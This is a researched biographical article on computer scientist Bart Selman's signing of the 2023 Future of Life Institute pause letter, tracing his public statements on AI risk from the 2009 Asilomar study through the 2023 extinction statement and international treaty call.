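# Bart Selman and the 2023 Open Letter Calling for a Pause in AI Training

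## The pause letter and Selman's signature

In March 2023 Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in the training of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, wrote and published the letter, which is titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments" and commonly known as the pause letter. The PDF edition of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) ends with a sample of the most prominent signatories, and Selman is third on the list. Ahead of him are Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner who founded the Mila institute in Montreal, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, whose names made the headlines, come after him. Selman's entry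 reads "Cornell, Professor of Computer Science, past president of AAAI". AAAI is the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which describes itself as a nonprofit scientific society dating from 1979.

Selman worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories before moving to Cornell. Much of his research concerns how computers can reason and search when there are too many possibilities to check one by one. A typical problem is satisfiability, which involves finding values for many true-or-false variables that make a logical formula true. WalkSAT, a method he helped develop, starts from a random guess, picks a part of the formula that the guess leaves false, flips one variable in that part, and repeats. He has also worked on planning, the search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence*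 (2021), he described a program for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban that found solutions of 1,500 to 2,000 steps, where older planners had managed about a hundred. According to the biography published with his *Presidential Address* (2022), he also co-chaired a national study that produced a 20-year roadmap for US government investment in AI research. In 2016 he and his Cornell colleague Joseph Halpern joined Russell in founding the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which studies how to make AI systems beneficial to people. He was president of AAAI from 2020 to 2022.

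Under AAAI's rules, a president serves two further years as Past President, so Selman probably still held that office in March 2023. His signature was still not an act of the society, since the list names individuals with their affiliations and AAAI is not among the signatories.

### What the letter asked for

The pause letter used GPT-4 as its benchmark. GPT-4 is a large language model (a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce its own), which the company OpenAI had released about a week before the letter's date. Martin Coulter wrote in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it could hold human-like conversation, compose songs and summarise long documents. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the year before, and rival companies had since hurried to launch their own products.

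The Future of Life Institute (FLI) addressed its request to all AI laboratories and wanted every key actor to take part. But in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which appeared two days after the letter became news, FLI wrote that the request concerned only "a very small pool of actors" able to train the systems it covered.

The letter asked these laboratories to stop *training* any system more powerful than GPT-4. Training is the stage before release in which developers run data through a model to set its internal values, and for the largest models it takes large numbers of specialised chips. The letter did not say how to measure "more powerful", as Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* on the day the news broke. FLI replied in its FAQ that most researchers accept the total amount of computation in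 a training run as a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to every run above some threshold, but it did not name one. It would have been difficult for an outsider to set the threshold at GPT-4's level anyway, because OpenAI had left out details about the model that developers normally publish. Akhil (2023) complained about this omission in *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*, an issue of FLI's own newsletter.

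The pause was to begin immediately and last at least six months. The letter contains no explicit test for when training could resume, but it sets a general condition that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Under this condition, systems with larger potential effects require greater confidence.

FLI wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" but gave no method for verifying it, another omission that Kahn noted. The closest it came was a separate proposal to track large pools of computing power, which would let an inspector see where a very large training run was possible. But governments and developers were supposed to build that tracking system during the pause, so it could not have been used to verify the pause from its first day.

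FLI called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not pause quickly. It did not specify which governments should act, under what legal powers, or how long they should wait.

FLI also set out work to fill the time. Laboratories and independent experts would jointly write safety protocols for the design and development of advanced AI, and outside experts would audit compliance. The standard was high: a system that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". As legal precedent FLI cited the AI principles of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, though the passage it quoted requires only that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk", which is a good deal weaker. Researchers would meanwhile turn to making existing systems more accurate, robust, transparent and interpretable (that is, easier for people to understand from the inside).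 In parallel, developers would work with policymakers on at least the following:

- new regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
- watermarking and provenance systems, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical safety research
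- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

FLI conceded in the FAQ that nobody could have built all this in six months. It hoped that companies then racing each other would use the time to coordinate, and that the proposal would build political will for the work that would take longer.

FLI wrote in the letter that it did not want a pause on AI development in general, and in the FAQ that it was not asking for a ban on research or on systems already on the market. Under the proposed pause, ChatGPT could have stayed online, companies could have kept building products with GPT-4, and a university group could have kept training a Sokoban solver.

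### The letter's stated reasons

The reasons in the letter are those of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI says its staff wrote the text in consultation with AI experts "such as" Bengio and Russell and with the heads of several AI-focused organisations, and that the other signatories took no part and learned of the letter only when they were asked to sign. Selman had worked with Russell for years, but FLI does not name him among the people it consulted. FLI's later clarifications in its FAQ do not show how Selman read the letter either, because the FAQ opens with a disclaimer that its answers do not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

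FLI began the letter with the premise that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society. It cited a dozen works in support, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a well-known paper on the harms of large language models. Some of the cited researchers objected to the use of their work. The Asilomar AI Principles, a list from a 2017 FLI conference, call for planning and care in proportion to how much advanced AI could change. FLI wrote that no such planning was under way and that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control.

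FLI then asks four questions in the letter. Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda? Should we automate away all the jobs, even the fulfilling ones? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might come to outnumber and replace us? Should we risk losing control of our civilisation? FLI argued that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide such matters. GPT-4 could already write propaganda, and a halt to training its successors would not have prevented that, whereas minds that could replace humanity would require far more capable systems. A reader could sign with only propaganda or only the replacement of humanity in mind.

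FLI also quoted a recent OpenAI statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increased their computing power. FLI agreed and said that point had come. As evidence that society can hold back a technology, it cited human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism such as a virus new abilities) and eugenics.

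In the FAQ, FLI argued for a collective pause because it believed that the laboratories wanted to slow down but feared losing ground to competitors if they did so alone. A public commitment by all of them would remove that pressure. This also explains why the letter calls for a pause that outsiders can verify, since a company that suspects its rivals of cheating would still have a reason to keep going.

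### Two dates and some false names

The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became public news on 29 March. Kahn's report in *Fortune* appeared early that morning, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* gives 29 March as the day Bengio and the others co-signed. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study by two MIT students, reports that FLI had approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures individually and obtained their signatures weeks before publication, so 29 March cannot be the signing date for everyone. FLI had put the text under a press embargo, which probably accounts for the week between the two dates. FLI counts the six months from 22 March and marked their end on 22 September.

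Someone broke the embargo by sharing the letter on social media, and pranksters began adding names through the sign-up form. Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, found OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Bill Gates near the top of the list before the embargo was due to end. Anthony Aguirre of FLI replied that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its checks. Altman's name then reappeared, along with the rapper Ja Rule's. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* reported that other false entries included the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun. LeCun said on Twitter that he did not support the letter.

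Selman's name is near the top of the same list, but there is no good reason to doubt that he signed. FLI stopped displaying new names while it caught up on vetting, and posted a notice that it had "independently and directly verified" the signatures near the top. It repeated in the FAQ that those names were genuine. On a page about its open letters, the Future of Life Institute (2016) says it counts a signature as verified if its staff have confirmed it by direct contact or the signer has declared it publicly online. All these assurances come from FLI, which had its own credibility to protect. But FLI already knew Selman, who had been a guest on its podcast in 2021. He was also still third in the PDF that FLI generated on 5 May 2023, five weeks after the false names had made the news.

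Selman's reasons for signing are harder to establish. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told them that he "disagreed with almost every line". Others did want a pause. The sample is small and self-selected, so it gives no basis for guessing at Selman's own reasons, but it does show that signing did not necessarily mean agreeing with the whole letter. When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) carried statements by eight prominent signatories, including Bengio and Russell but not Selman.

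### How many people signed

Published signature totals range from about 1,100 to more than 50,000. Part of the spread is growth over time, but growth doesn't explain the gap between two figures from 31 March 2023, when Reuters reported more than 1,800 signatures and FLI's newsletter reported more than 30,000. The vetting backlog probably explains it. FLI was still accepting signatures but had held back their display, so a journalist who read the public list saw a small fraction of the names submitted. Longterm Wiki, a third-party reference site, gives another total.

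| Date of figure | Signatures | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 March 2023 | over 1,100 | Kahn |
| 31 March 2023 | over 1,800 | Reuters |
| 31 March 2023 | over 30,000 | Akhil |
| 5 May 2023 | 27,565 | Future of Life Institute, PDF of the letter |
| June 2023 | over 50,000 | Struckman and Kupiec |
| undated | over 33,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute, web page of the letter |

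The May total is lower than the one in the March newsletter, perhaps because FLI was removing false and duplicate entries. The figure of 50,000 probably includes submissions that FLI had not checked, though Struckman and Kupiec do not explain what they counted. The best single number is 31,810, the total FLI now displays.

### The outcome

No pause followed. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledged in its newsletter *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* that one "never materialized". A year after the letter's date, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies.

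## Selman's earlier statements on AI risk, 2009 to 2021

Selman had been speaking publicly about the risks of AI for nearly fourteen years when he signed the pause letter. He began as co-chair of a study whose members mostly thought the public worried too much about runaway machines. By 2021 he was saying that AI posed an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. His recommendations changed much less: research, safeguards and, in some areas, regulation. In his known statements from those years, he never proposed a halt to training AI systems.

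### The 2009 Asilomar study

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of AAAI, commissioned a study of AI's long-term future and co-chaired it with Selman. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, including the two chairs. In its terms of reference, AAAI asked the panel to separate myth from reality in people's anxieties about AI. It also asked whether researchers needed guidelines, or policies to constrain what autonomous systems do.

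The panel talked by email and phone for several months, then met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, on the California coast. Selman and Horvitz moderated a public briefing on 15 July, listed in the IJCAI conference programme as *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). Ten days later, The New York Times published *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), a headline close to the opposite of what most of the panel thought. The chairs' interim report followed in August.

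*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes a panel with three working groups. The group on "pace, concerns, control" took up fears familiar from science fiction, including an "intelligence explosion", in which computers begin designing computers more intelligent than themselves. The panel was sceptical overall about such an explosion and about a large-scale loss of control, but it wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do. Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" properly, so that they could study how likely its different forms were. The group advised telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to nearer-term problems.

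A second group dealt with those nearer problems. It recommended work on privacy, on smooth handovers between automated systems and people, and on machines that can explain their reasoning and their uncertainty. It also worried that criminals and hostile governments might use future malware that learns about a person or an organisation over a long period and then acts in secret. The group wanted defensive research to start before anyone had seen such an attack. The third group considered ethical and legal questions, including who is liable when an autonomous system does something damaging that nobody foresaw, and how people are affected by machines that appear to care about them.

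The scepticism was not unanimous. One panellist, David McAllester, told a Computational Complexity blogger that computers would definitely out-think humans eventually, possibly within a couple of decades (*The Singularity*, 2009). Outside the panel, the essay *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* disputes the interim report along with other reassurances about AI.

The choice of Asilomar recalled a 1975 meeting there, at which molecular biologists discussed recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists have cut and recombined) during a moratorium on that research. Horvitz and Selman welcomed the symbolism of scientists taking responsibility for their work, but wrote that the two cases were otherwise different. The biologists had faced urgent, fast-moving developments, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful" progress, at a pace its own researchers openly called disappointing.

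These findings are the panel's. Selman co-wrote the summary, but it does not record where he stood on the questions that divided the members. The chairs had promised a final report, but the text later reprinted in a scholarly book was still the interim version (Horvitz and Selman, 2012, *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*). Selman gave his own view on the Future of Life Institute podcast in 2021, where he said the general view had been that it was almost too early to worry. He thought that was correct at the time, because AI was still an academic discipline with few working products.

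### Second thoughts, about five years later

In *Intelligence Explosion*, an undated set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman described a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. The panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field alarmist. By the time of the slides, progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

His main explanation was that machine perception had begun to work. For decades, researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that visual and audio information would come from elsewhere. Once systems could interpret images and sound, all those methods became useful in the real world. He also pointed to neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many simple connected units. Their core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing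 power and data to work. Many researchers had given up on them, and he noted that the field had not predicted their success.

The slides also contain his most direct early comment on restraint. He wrote that AI researchers had reached no consensus on what to do, and he returned to the 1975 comparison. The biologists' experiments had posed immediate physical risks, and containment, including a ban on certain experiments, had done much to reduce them. AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but restricting the underlying technologies would be much harder because face recognition already existed and cars and trading systems needed autonomy. He thought safeguards were more promising, such as mathematically provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate AI module to monitor the main one.

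That is quite different from a call to stop training, though his objection concerned general techniques with many ordinary uses. He did not discuss a temporary limit on the largest training runs.

### The 2015 letter and FLI's grant

Ju (2015), in *Cornell joins pleas for responsible AI research*, reported that Selman and his Cornell colleague Carla Gomes helped write FLI's first big open letter on AI. Selman is not known to have been as closely involved in drafting the pause letter. When AAAI's magazine reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) with its earliest signatories in order, Selman was fourth, after Russell, then-AAAI president Tom Dietterich, and Horvitz.

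The text, which FLI keeps online as Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), calls for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", so that systems do what people want them to do. It cites the 2009 Asilomar study as a forerunner and asks nobody to stop or slow down. That probably helps explain the breadth of its support. The founders of the AI company DeepMind signed, as did Yann LeCun, who would reject the pause letter eight years later. (FLI's page gives a publication date of 28 October 2015, but Ju had already counted nearly 10,000 signatories in August.)

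Musk then pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists first-round awards of $6.5 million to 37 researchers, an average of about $176,000. Selman's project was among the smaller ones; Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bart Selman*, gives its recommended award as $24,950.

The project was about whether progress would speed up again once AI reached roughly human level, and how soon superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence across essentially all tasks) might follow. Selman planned to use computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If the work doubles with every added element, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more elements, so more computing power would add little ability on that kind of task, though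 it might add a lot on others. The abstract in Kumar also mentions a "general consensus" among researchers that AI would reach human level on a range of cognitive tasks within one or two decades.

Selman stressed a more immediate problem to Ju, saying that technology had "arguably" begun to take away more jobs than it created and that this economic effect might not be getting enough study. He ranked concerns similarly when he organised a symposium, *Emergence of Intelligent Machines*, at the 2016 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. In the introduction to an online question session, *Science AMA Series*, Selman, Vardi and Wallach wrote that killer robots were a concern but that fitting autonomous systems into society concerned them more.

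### The Asilomar AI Principles

FLI brought AI researchers back to Asilomar in January 2017 for a conference that produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. Selman sat on its superintelligence panel with Musk, Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, Metz (2018) reported that the panellists answered "Yes" one after another when asked if superintelligence was possible, until Musk got a laugh by saying "No".

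Selman signed the principles and explained why soon afterwards. He is not known to have given a similar explanation for the pause letter. He told Conn (2017), in *Bart Selman Interview*, that most of the principles had sounded very reasonable and that AI companies and researchers needed guidelines now that their work affected society.

One principle Selman discussed was the call for careful planning that FLI later quoted in the pause letter. He agreed with it, but said that society faces many risks and that "some group of people" should study this one, though perhaps not everyone on Earth needed to worry about it. He took a similar view of catastrophic and existential risks. He was "quite certain" the probability was not zero, and thought even a small chance of a very large harm deserved serious work by part of the research community.

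He also described a danger from systems that are too stupid. A self-driving car does not understand what driving is, and a pedestrian may assume that an approaching car will brake at the last moment when it has not detected anyone. He expected this risk to fade as machines improved. He distinguished whether countries should avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons from whether they could, and thought the second question might be much harder.

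The 2017 interview ended with the benefits of AI, and Selman told Conn, "It's not something we should stop." He was talking about AI as a whole, so the remark doesn't directly contradict the pause letter, but it shows that he leaned toward continuing AI development at the time.

### Reasoning and trust in 2018

Selman's public comments in 2018 varied in tone. In June, Metz quoted him saying that AI systems were very powerful and that "we cannot understand their impact". In July, he gave an interview about the research FLI had funded. Creighton (2018) wrote in *Machine Reasoning and the Rise of Artificial General Intelligences* that superhuman AI could pose an existential threat, but the phrase is Creighton's. Selman talked about capabilities, saying that reasoning programs had gone from combining 200 or 300 facts to combining millions in about 25 years. He expected machines to remain "very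 much lacking in understanding" in ten years, and to have a young adult's knowledge in twenty or thirty.

He sounded calmer in December, at an event recorded in Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The panel was presenting an FLI-funded project at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, and Selman had co-chaired the project's first workshop. He did not expect a single superintelligence soon. He thought specialised systems would come first, in medicine, engineering and driving, so researchers would not immediately have to make a superintelligence trustworthy. He expected the near-term effects of these systems to be largely positive and hoped that his field, working with others, could manage the risks "quite well", though he thought autonomous weapons would be harder to deal with.

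Selman used chess to explain what he meant by trust. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, searched ahead so exhaustively that a simple trick for beating it was very unlikely to exist. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, was stronger, but nobody could rule out a hidden strategy that would defeat it easily. Selman hoped developers would choose the more trustworthy design even if it performed slightly worse. Engineers would exercise this kind of restraint system by system, and he did not suggest that anyone should impose it across the industry.

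### The 2021 interview

Selman, then president of AAAI, gave his fullest statement before the pause letter in a May 2021 interview with Lucas Perry on the Future of Life Institute podcast. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's, was probably 20 to 25 years away and almost inevitable. He was careful about the date because he had learned never to say that modern neural networks couldn't do something.

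Selman called alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend, a real and fundamental research question. A system trained on one objective may learn to achieve it in ways that violate basic human values. His harmless example was his own Sokoban program, which was skilled but had no general concept of a corner. A human player learns within a minute that a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, but the program had to learn this separately for each corner. When Perry suggested imagining that people found such a move morally abhorrent, Selman accepted this as an illustration of the alignment problem.

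Selman thought that alignment researchers sometimes overlooked the question of whose values a system should follow, and that people shared fewer values than those researchers assumed. He also feared that AI would become so useful and profitable that companies would give alignment low priority. He saw social media as a warning, because fairly simple algorithms that promoted whatever held people's attention had helped spread fake news, and the companies' business models made the problem hard to fix.

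Perry asked whether existential risk from AI was a legitimate threat. Selman said it "could develop as a threat" through runaway systems that nobody properly controlled, but the timescale was unclear to him. He expected attacks on computer networks to need attention much earlier. His biggest short-term worry was that AI would concentrate wealth in the few companies with the best systems and the most data. The worst longer-term case he described was autonomous weapons, which he thought could be as destructive as nuclear weapons.

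Selman was fairly optimistic about international racing. Competition between the United States and China brought in money, some of it for safety research, and better AI for healthcare or education would benefit both countries. He worried more about secrecy, because alignment would be harder to keep under control if countries stopped sharing their work. Perry objected that sharing could also speed up AGI and help malicious users. Selman conceded this but still favoured openness. Perry then asked why anyone would share a "final invention" that made all further help unnecessary. Selman replied that science has no endpoint and that even a country with the best AI would face rivals with nuclear weapons. This reply is the weakest part of his case, since it gives a dominant country reasons to be careful but little reason to share.

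Selman supported regulation where profit and the public interest conflict, and said rules might be needed to "level the playing field". FLI would later argue for a collective pause on similar grounds. He thought the self-driving car industry could largely regulate itself, because nobody would accept an unsafe car. He also warned about rules written without technical understanding. Europeans were discussing a right to an explanation of an AI system's decision, but he said a developer could easily produce a plausible explanation that left out race or gender and concealed the real basis for the decision. He favoured treaties on autonomous weapons, partly because countries could later use the same channels to address other AI risks.

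Near the end, Selman urged researchers to take alignment and safety seriously. He also worried that people might be so overwhelmed by the risks that they "decide not to develop positive capabilities". He wanted society to pursue the benefits as its main goal and manage the risks along the way.

His short profile in the Future of Life Institute's directory of researchers, *Bart Selman*, combines the same ideas. He writes that "we cannot fully understand the future path of AI" and concludes that society should put research resources into guarding against possible existential risks. The profile is undated, so he may have written it before or after the pause letter.

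### The 2009 study and the pause letter compared

| | 2009 Asilomar study | Pause letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main fears | Criminal and hostile uses, loss of privacy, unexpected behaviour, unclear liability, exaggerated public alarm | Propaganda, lost jobs, replacement by nonhuman minds, loss of control |
| View of loss of control | Unlikely on a large scale | Serious enough to act on at once |
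| Addressed to | AI researchers, with outreach to the public | AI laboratories, then governments |
| Main request | Research and vigilance | A halt to certain training, with safety work and regulation |

The calls for research and for restraint overlap somewhat. In the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also asked for public money for safety research and for more interpretable systems, much as the 2009 panel had wanted machines that could explain themselves. AAAI had also told the panel to consider policies that constrain AI systems. But those policies would have limited how a finished system behaves, while FLI wanted to stop developers from training one.

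Changes in AI account for much of the difference in audience and urgency. In 2009 the field was still largely academic, as Selman later recalled, so a panel of researchers addressed other researchers. By 2023 a few companies controlled the training runs that worried FLI. The chairs had also cited AI's slow progress when they distinguished their meeting from the one in 1975, but by Selman's account that description was out of date within about five years. Someone could therefore have agreed with the panel in 2009 and seen far more urgency in 2023 without changing their principles.

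There is only limited evidence that Selman himself changed his mind about the risk of losing control of AI. The panel thought such an outcome unlikely, whereas he called the existential risk "not zero" in 2017 and treated it as real in 2021. But a risk can be both unlikely and real, and his personal estimate in 2009 is unknown. His emphasis had clearly shifted well before the pause letter.

Selman's call for restraint is harder to explain, because faster progress alone had not led him to ask for it before. In the slides he described a dramatic acceleration and still preferred safeguards to restrictions on the underlying technology. In 2021 he was still worried that fear might keep people from building useful AI. He could have held those views and still supported a temporary pause on the largest training runs, or he may have changed his mind about restraint between May 2021 and March 2023.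 Deciding between these explanations would require a statement from Selman about why a halt had become workable or necessary, and he is not known to have made one through 2021.

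## What Selman signed and said after the letter

In the seven months after the pause letter, Selman signed at least three more public statements about AI. The last called for an international treaty that would restrict AI training for much longer than six months, and he supplied a comment for it. He is not known to have explained why he signed the pause letter or to have answered its critics.

The podcast *Artificial Intelligence and You* released a two-part interview with Selman on 30 October and 6 November 2023. The notes for the second part, AI and You's *Guest* (2023), list self-driving cars, AI programs as co-authors of research papers, and his view of AI's progress towards general intelligence. They do not mention the pause letter, though he may still have discussed it. Struckman and Kupiec do not thank him by name in their study of early signatories, but some of their contributors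 chose to stay anonymous.

### The AAAI leaders' letter

Selman was one of 19 current, incoming and former AAAI presidents who signed a joint letter on AI's benefits and risks. The copy on AAAI's website is undated, but the letter is from 2023 and probably came out in early April, about a week after the pause letter made the news. Martha Pollack, then Cornell's president, signed as a former AAAI president. The signatories wrote that their views were not necessarily those of their institutions. Like Selman, Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia, who led AAAI from 2005 to 2007, signed both this letter and the pause letter.

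The AAAI leaders wanted to offer "a balanced perspective on managing the progress in the field". They started with existing benefits, such as navigation systems and thousands of daily cancer screenings, then described newer ones in protein research and weather prediction. Next they listed their concerns and some possible remedies. One was to use AI itself for oversight and guardrails. Selman had proposed a similar idea in his slides about a decade earlier, with a separate AI module monitoring the main one. The AAAI leaders did not mention the pause letter or ask for a pause.

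| | Pause letter | AAAI leaders' letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harms named | Propaganda, lost jobs, replacement by nonhuman minds, loss of control | Errors, bias, loss of privacy, new tools for bad actors, effects on jobs |
| Limit on training | Six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | None |
| Requests to companies | Pause, and write shared safety protocols that outside experts audit | Give university researchers access to models, resources and expertise, and share information about safety and fairness work |
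| Requests to governments | A moratorium if companies do not pause, new regulators, tracking of computing power, liability rules, money for safety research | Resources for research on large models, better risk assessment, regulation of applications, action against criminal uses |
| Requests to researchers | Make existing systems more accurate, transparent and robust | Expand work on safety, ethics and the effects of AI on society |

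Taken literally, the two sets of requests are compatible. The AAAI leaders asked for nothing that required training a system more powerful than GPT-4 in the next six months. The pause, as the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had stressed, covered only the largest training runs, and universities were not doing any of that size. Meeting one set of requests could even have helped meet the other. FLI wanted researchers to spend the pause making existing systems safer and easier to understand, and academics could do little of that for GPT-4 without better access to it.

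The two letters differ on where the danger lies. The AAAI leaders asked governments to "insightfully regulate applications", meaning how people use AI, whereas FLI wanted to restrict the development of the systems themselves. A rule about how hospitals use AI, for example, would not stop a training run. The AAAI leaders also left out loss of control and the replacement of humanity, and the case for halting training is much weaker without those risks. Someone worried mainly about bias or privacy could ask for better products without asking for a halt to training.

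The request that governments give scientists the resources to "perform research on large-scale models" is also ambiguous. It could mean examining companies' models or building new ones. If publicly funded laboratories kept building larger models, they would eventually exceed any fixed limit on training.

The two positions are probably compatible if the pause lasts six months, because no publicly funded laboratory was likely to reach GPT-4's level that quickly. They are harder to reconcile if the moratorium is long. The tone also differs. The word "balanced", coming so soon after the pause letter, looks like a mild rebuke to it, though the signatories did not say so.

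It is hard to tell how much of this applies to Selman personally. A text that 19 people sign probably contains only what all of them could accept, so the lack of a call for a pause is weak evidence of what any one of them thought. The request for access to company models was also partly in the signatories' own interest, since 14 of the 19 gave a university as their affiliation. But Selman had wanted more support for academic AI research well before 2023, and the 20-year roadmap he co-chaired was about government investment in the field.

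### The extinction statement

The extinction statement is narrower. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, announced it on 30 May 2023, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). In one sentence, the signatories call for preventing human extinction by AI to be a "global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The list of signatories published with the center's *Statement on AI Risk* includes Selman. It also includes Sam Altman and Bill Gates, whose names pranksters had added to the pause letter two months earlier.

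The statement gave no probability or date for extinction and proposed no policy to prevent it. The organisers said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might make this easier and show how many experts shared the concern. Because the statement proposed no policy, people who disagreed about what to do could still sign it. Altman signed it while running OpenAI, which had built GPT-4.

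People could sign the pause letter without fearing extinction, as many of those who answered Struckman and Kupiec had done. The extinction statement names no other harm from AI, so Selman's signature on it is much better evidence that he took the risk of extinction seriously in 2023.

The statement he signed also goes somewhat further than his remarks in 2017, when he asked only for part of the research community to work on catastrophic risks. Making extinction risk a global priority would involve governments and a lot of money. But signing doesn't mean he considered extinction likely, since he argued in 2017 that even a small chance justified serious work.

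Eric Horvitz signed as well. He and Selman had chaired the 2009 Asilomar study, in which one group advised researchers to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. Fourteen years later, both chairs were telling the public to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside nuclear war. The two messages would have given the public very different ideas of how much to worry, though they don't strictly contradict each other. An unlikely disaster can still be a priority, and the group's advice in 2009 did not necessarily reflect the chairs' own views.

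### The call for an international treaty

On 30 October 2023, two days before Britain opened the first global AI safety summit, Selman appeared among the signatories of an open letter calling for an international AI treaty. Tolga Bilge, a British forecaster and master's student in mathematics, led the initiative. Other signatories included Bengio, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher who had recently briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks.

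The central aim of the treaty would be to prevent an "unchecked escalation" in what AI systems can do while keeping their benefits. *Urging an International AI Treaty* sets out four parts:

- **Limits on computing power.** Countries would agree on the most computation that anyone could use to train a single model.
- **A joint safety laboratory.** Countries would pool money and expertise for safety research, on the model of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.
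- **Access to safe models.** Outside developers could use models whose abilities stayed within estimated safe limits, which would give countries and companies less reason to race.
- **A compliance commission.** An international body would monitor whether everyone kept to the treaty, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology.

The limit on computing power would fall over time to make up for better algorithms. If researchers found a way to get the same abilities from half the computation, a developer could stay under an unchanged limit and build a system that would previously have needed twice the permitted amount. The treaty countries would have to halve the limit to keep abilities at the same level.

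This proposal is more demanding than the pause letter in most respects. FLI had asked for a pause of at least six months and given no method for verifying it, while the treaty's supporters wanted a lasting limit and an institution to monitor it. The treaty would also take much longer to start because governments would first have to negotiate and ratify it, while companies could in principle have paused at once.

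Selman's comment appears in the organisers' press release, which Content Engine reprinted as *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023). He said that ChatGPT could reason and make decisions better than "most humans", and that companies would have strong commercial reasons to develop and release even more capable systems as quickly as possible. He said the technology had many positive uses, but that its potential risks and negative effects were "not yet understood". He concluded that countries needed an agreement "to control and manage these risks".

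Of Selman's known comments from after March 2023, this one comes closest to an argument for restraint. He made it seven months after the pause letter, to explain his support for a treaty, and it would be a mistake to treat it as his reason for signing in March. The same reasoning could support a pause, because more time would help if companies are rushing ahead with something nobody understands. He didn't say which parts of the treaty mattered most to him or mention limits on computing power.

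Selman's most striking claim was that ChatGPT could out-reason most people. Five years earlier, in 2018, he had expected machines to remain "very much lacking in understanding" for another ten years. He offered no test or example to support the new claim, and his long-standing colleague Stuart Russell had been more reserved in April 2023. In a newspaper article that Struckman and Kupiec quote, Russell described GPT-4 as limited in its ability to form and carry out complex plans, though he added that future versions might not be. Both remarks can be true, since a system can answer hard questions well and still be poor at long plans, but Selman's makes the situation sound more urgent.

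Selman had already raised the worry about commercial pressure in the 2021 interview. In that interview he favoured treaties on autonomous weapons, and by October 2023 he wanted countries to agree on the risks of general-purpose AI.

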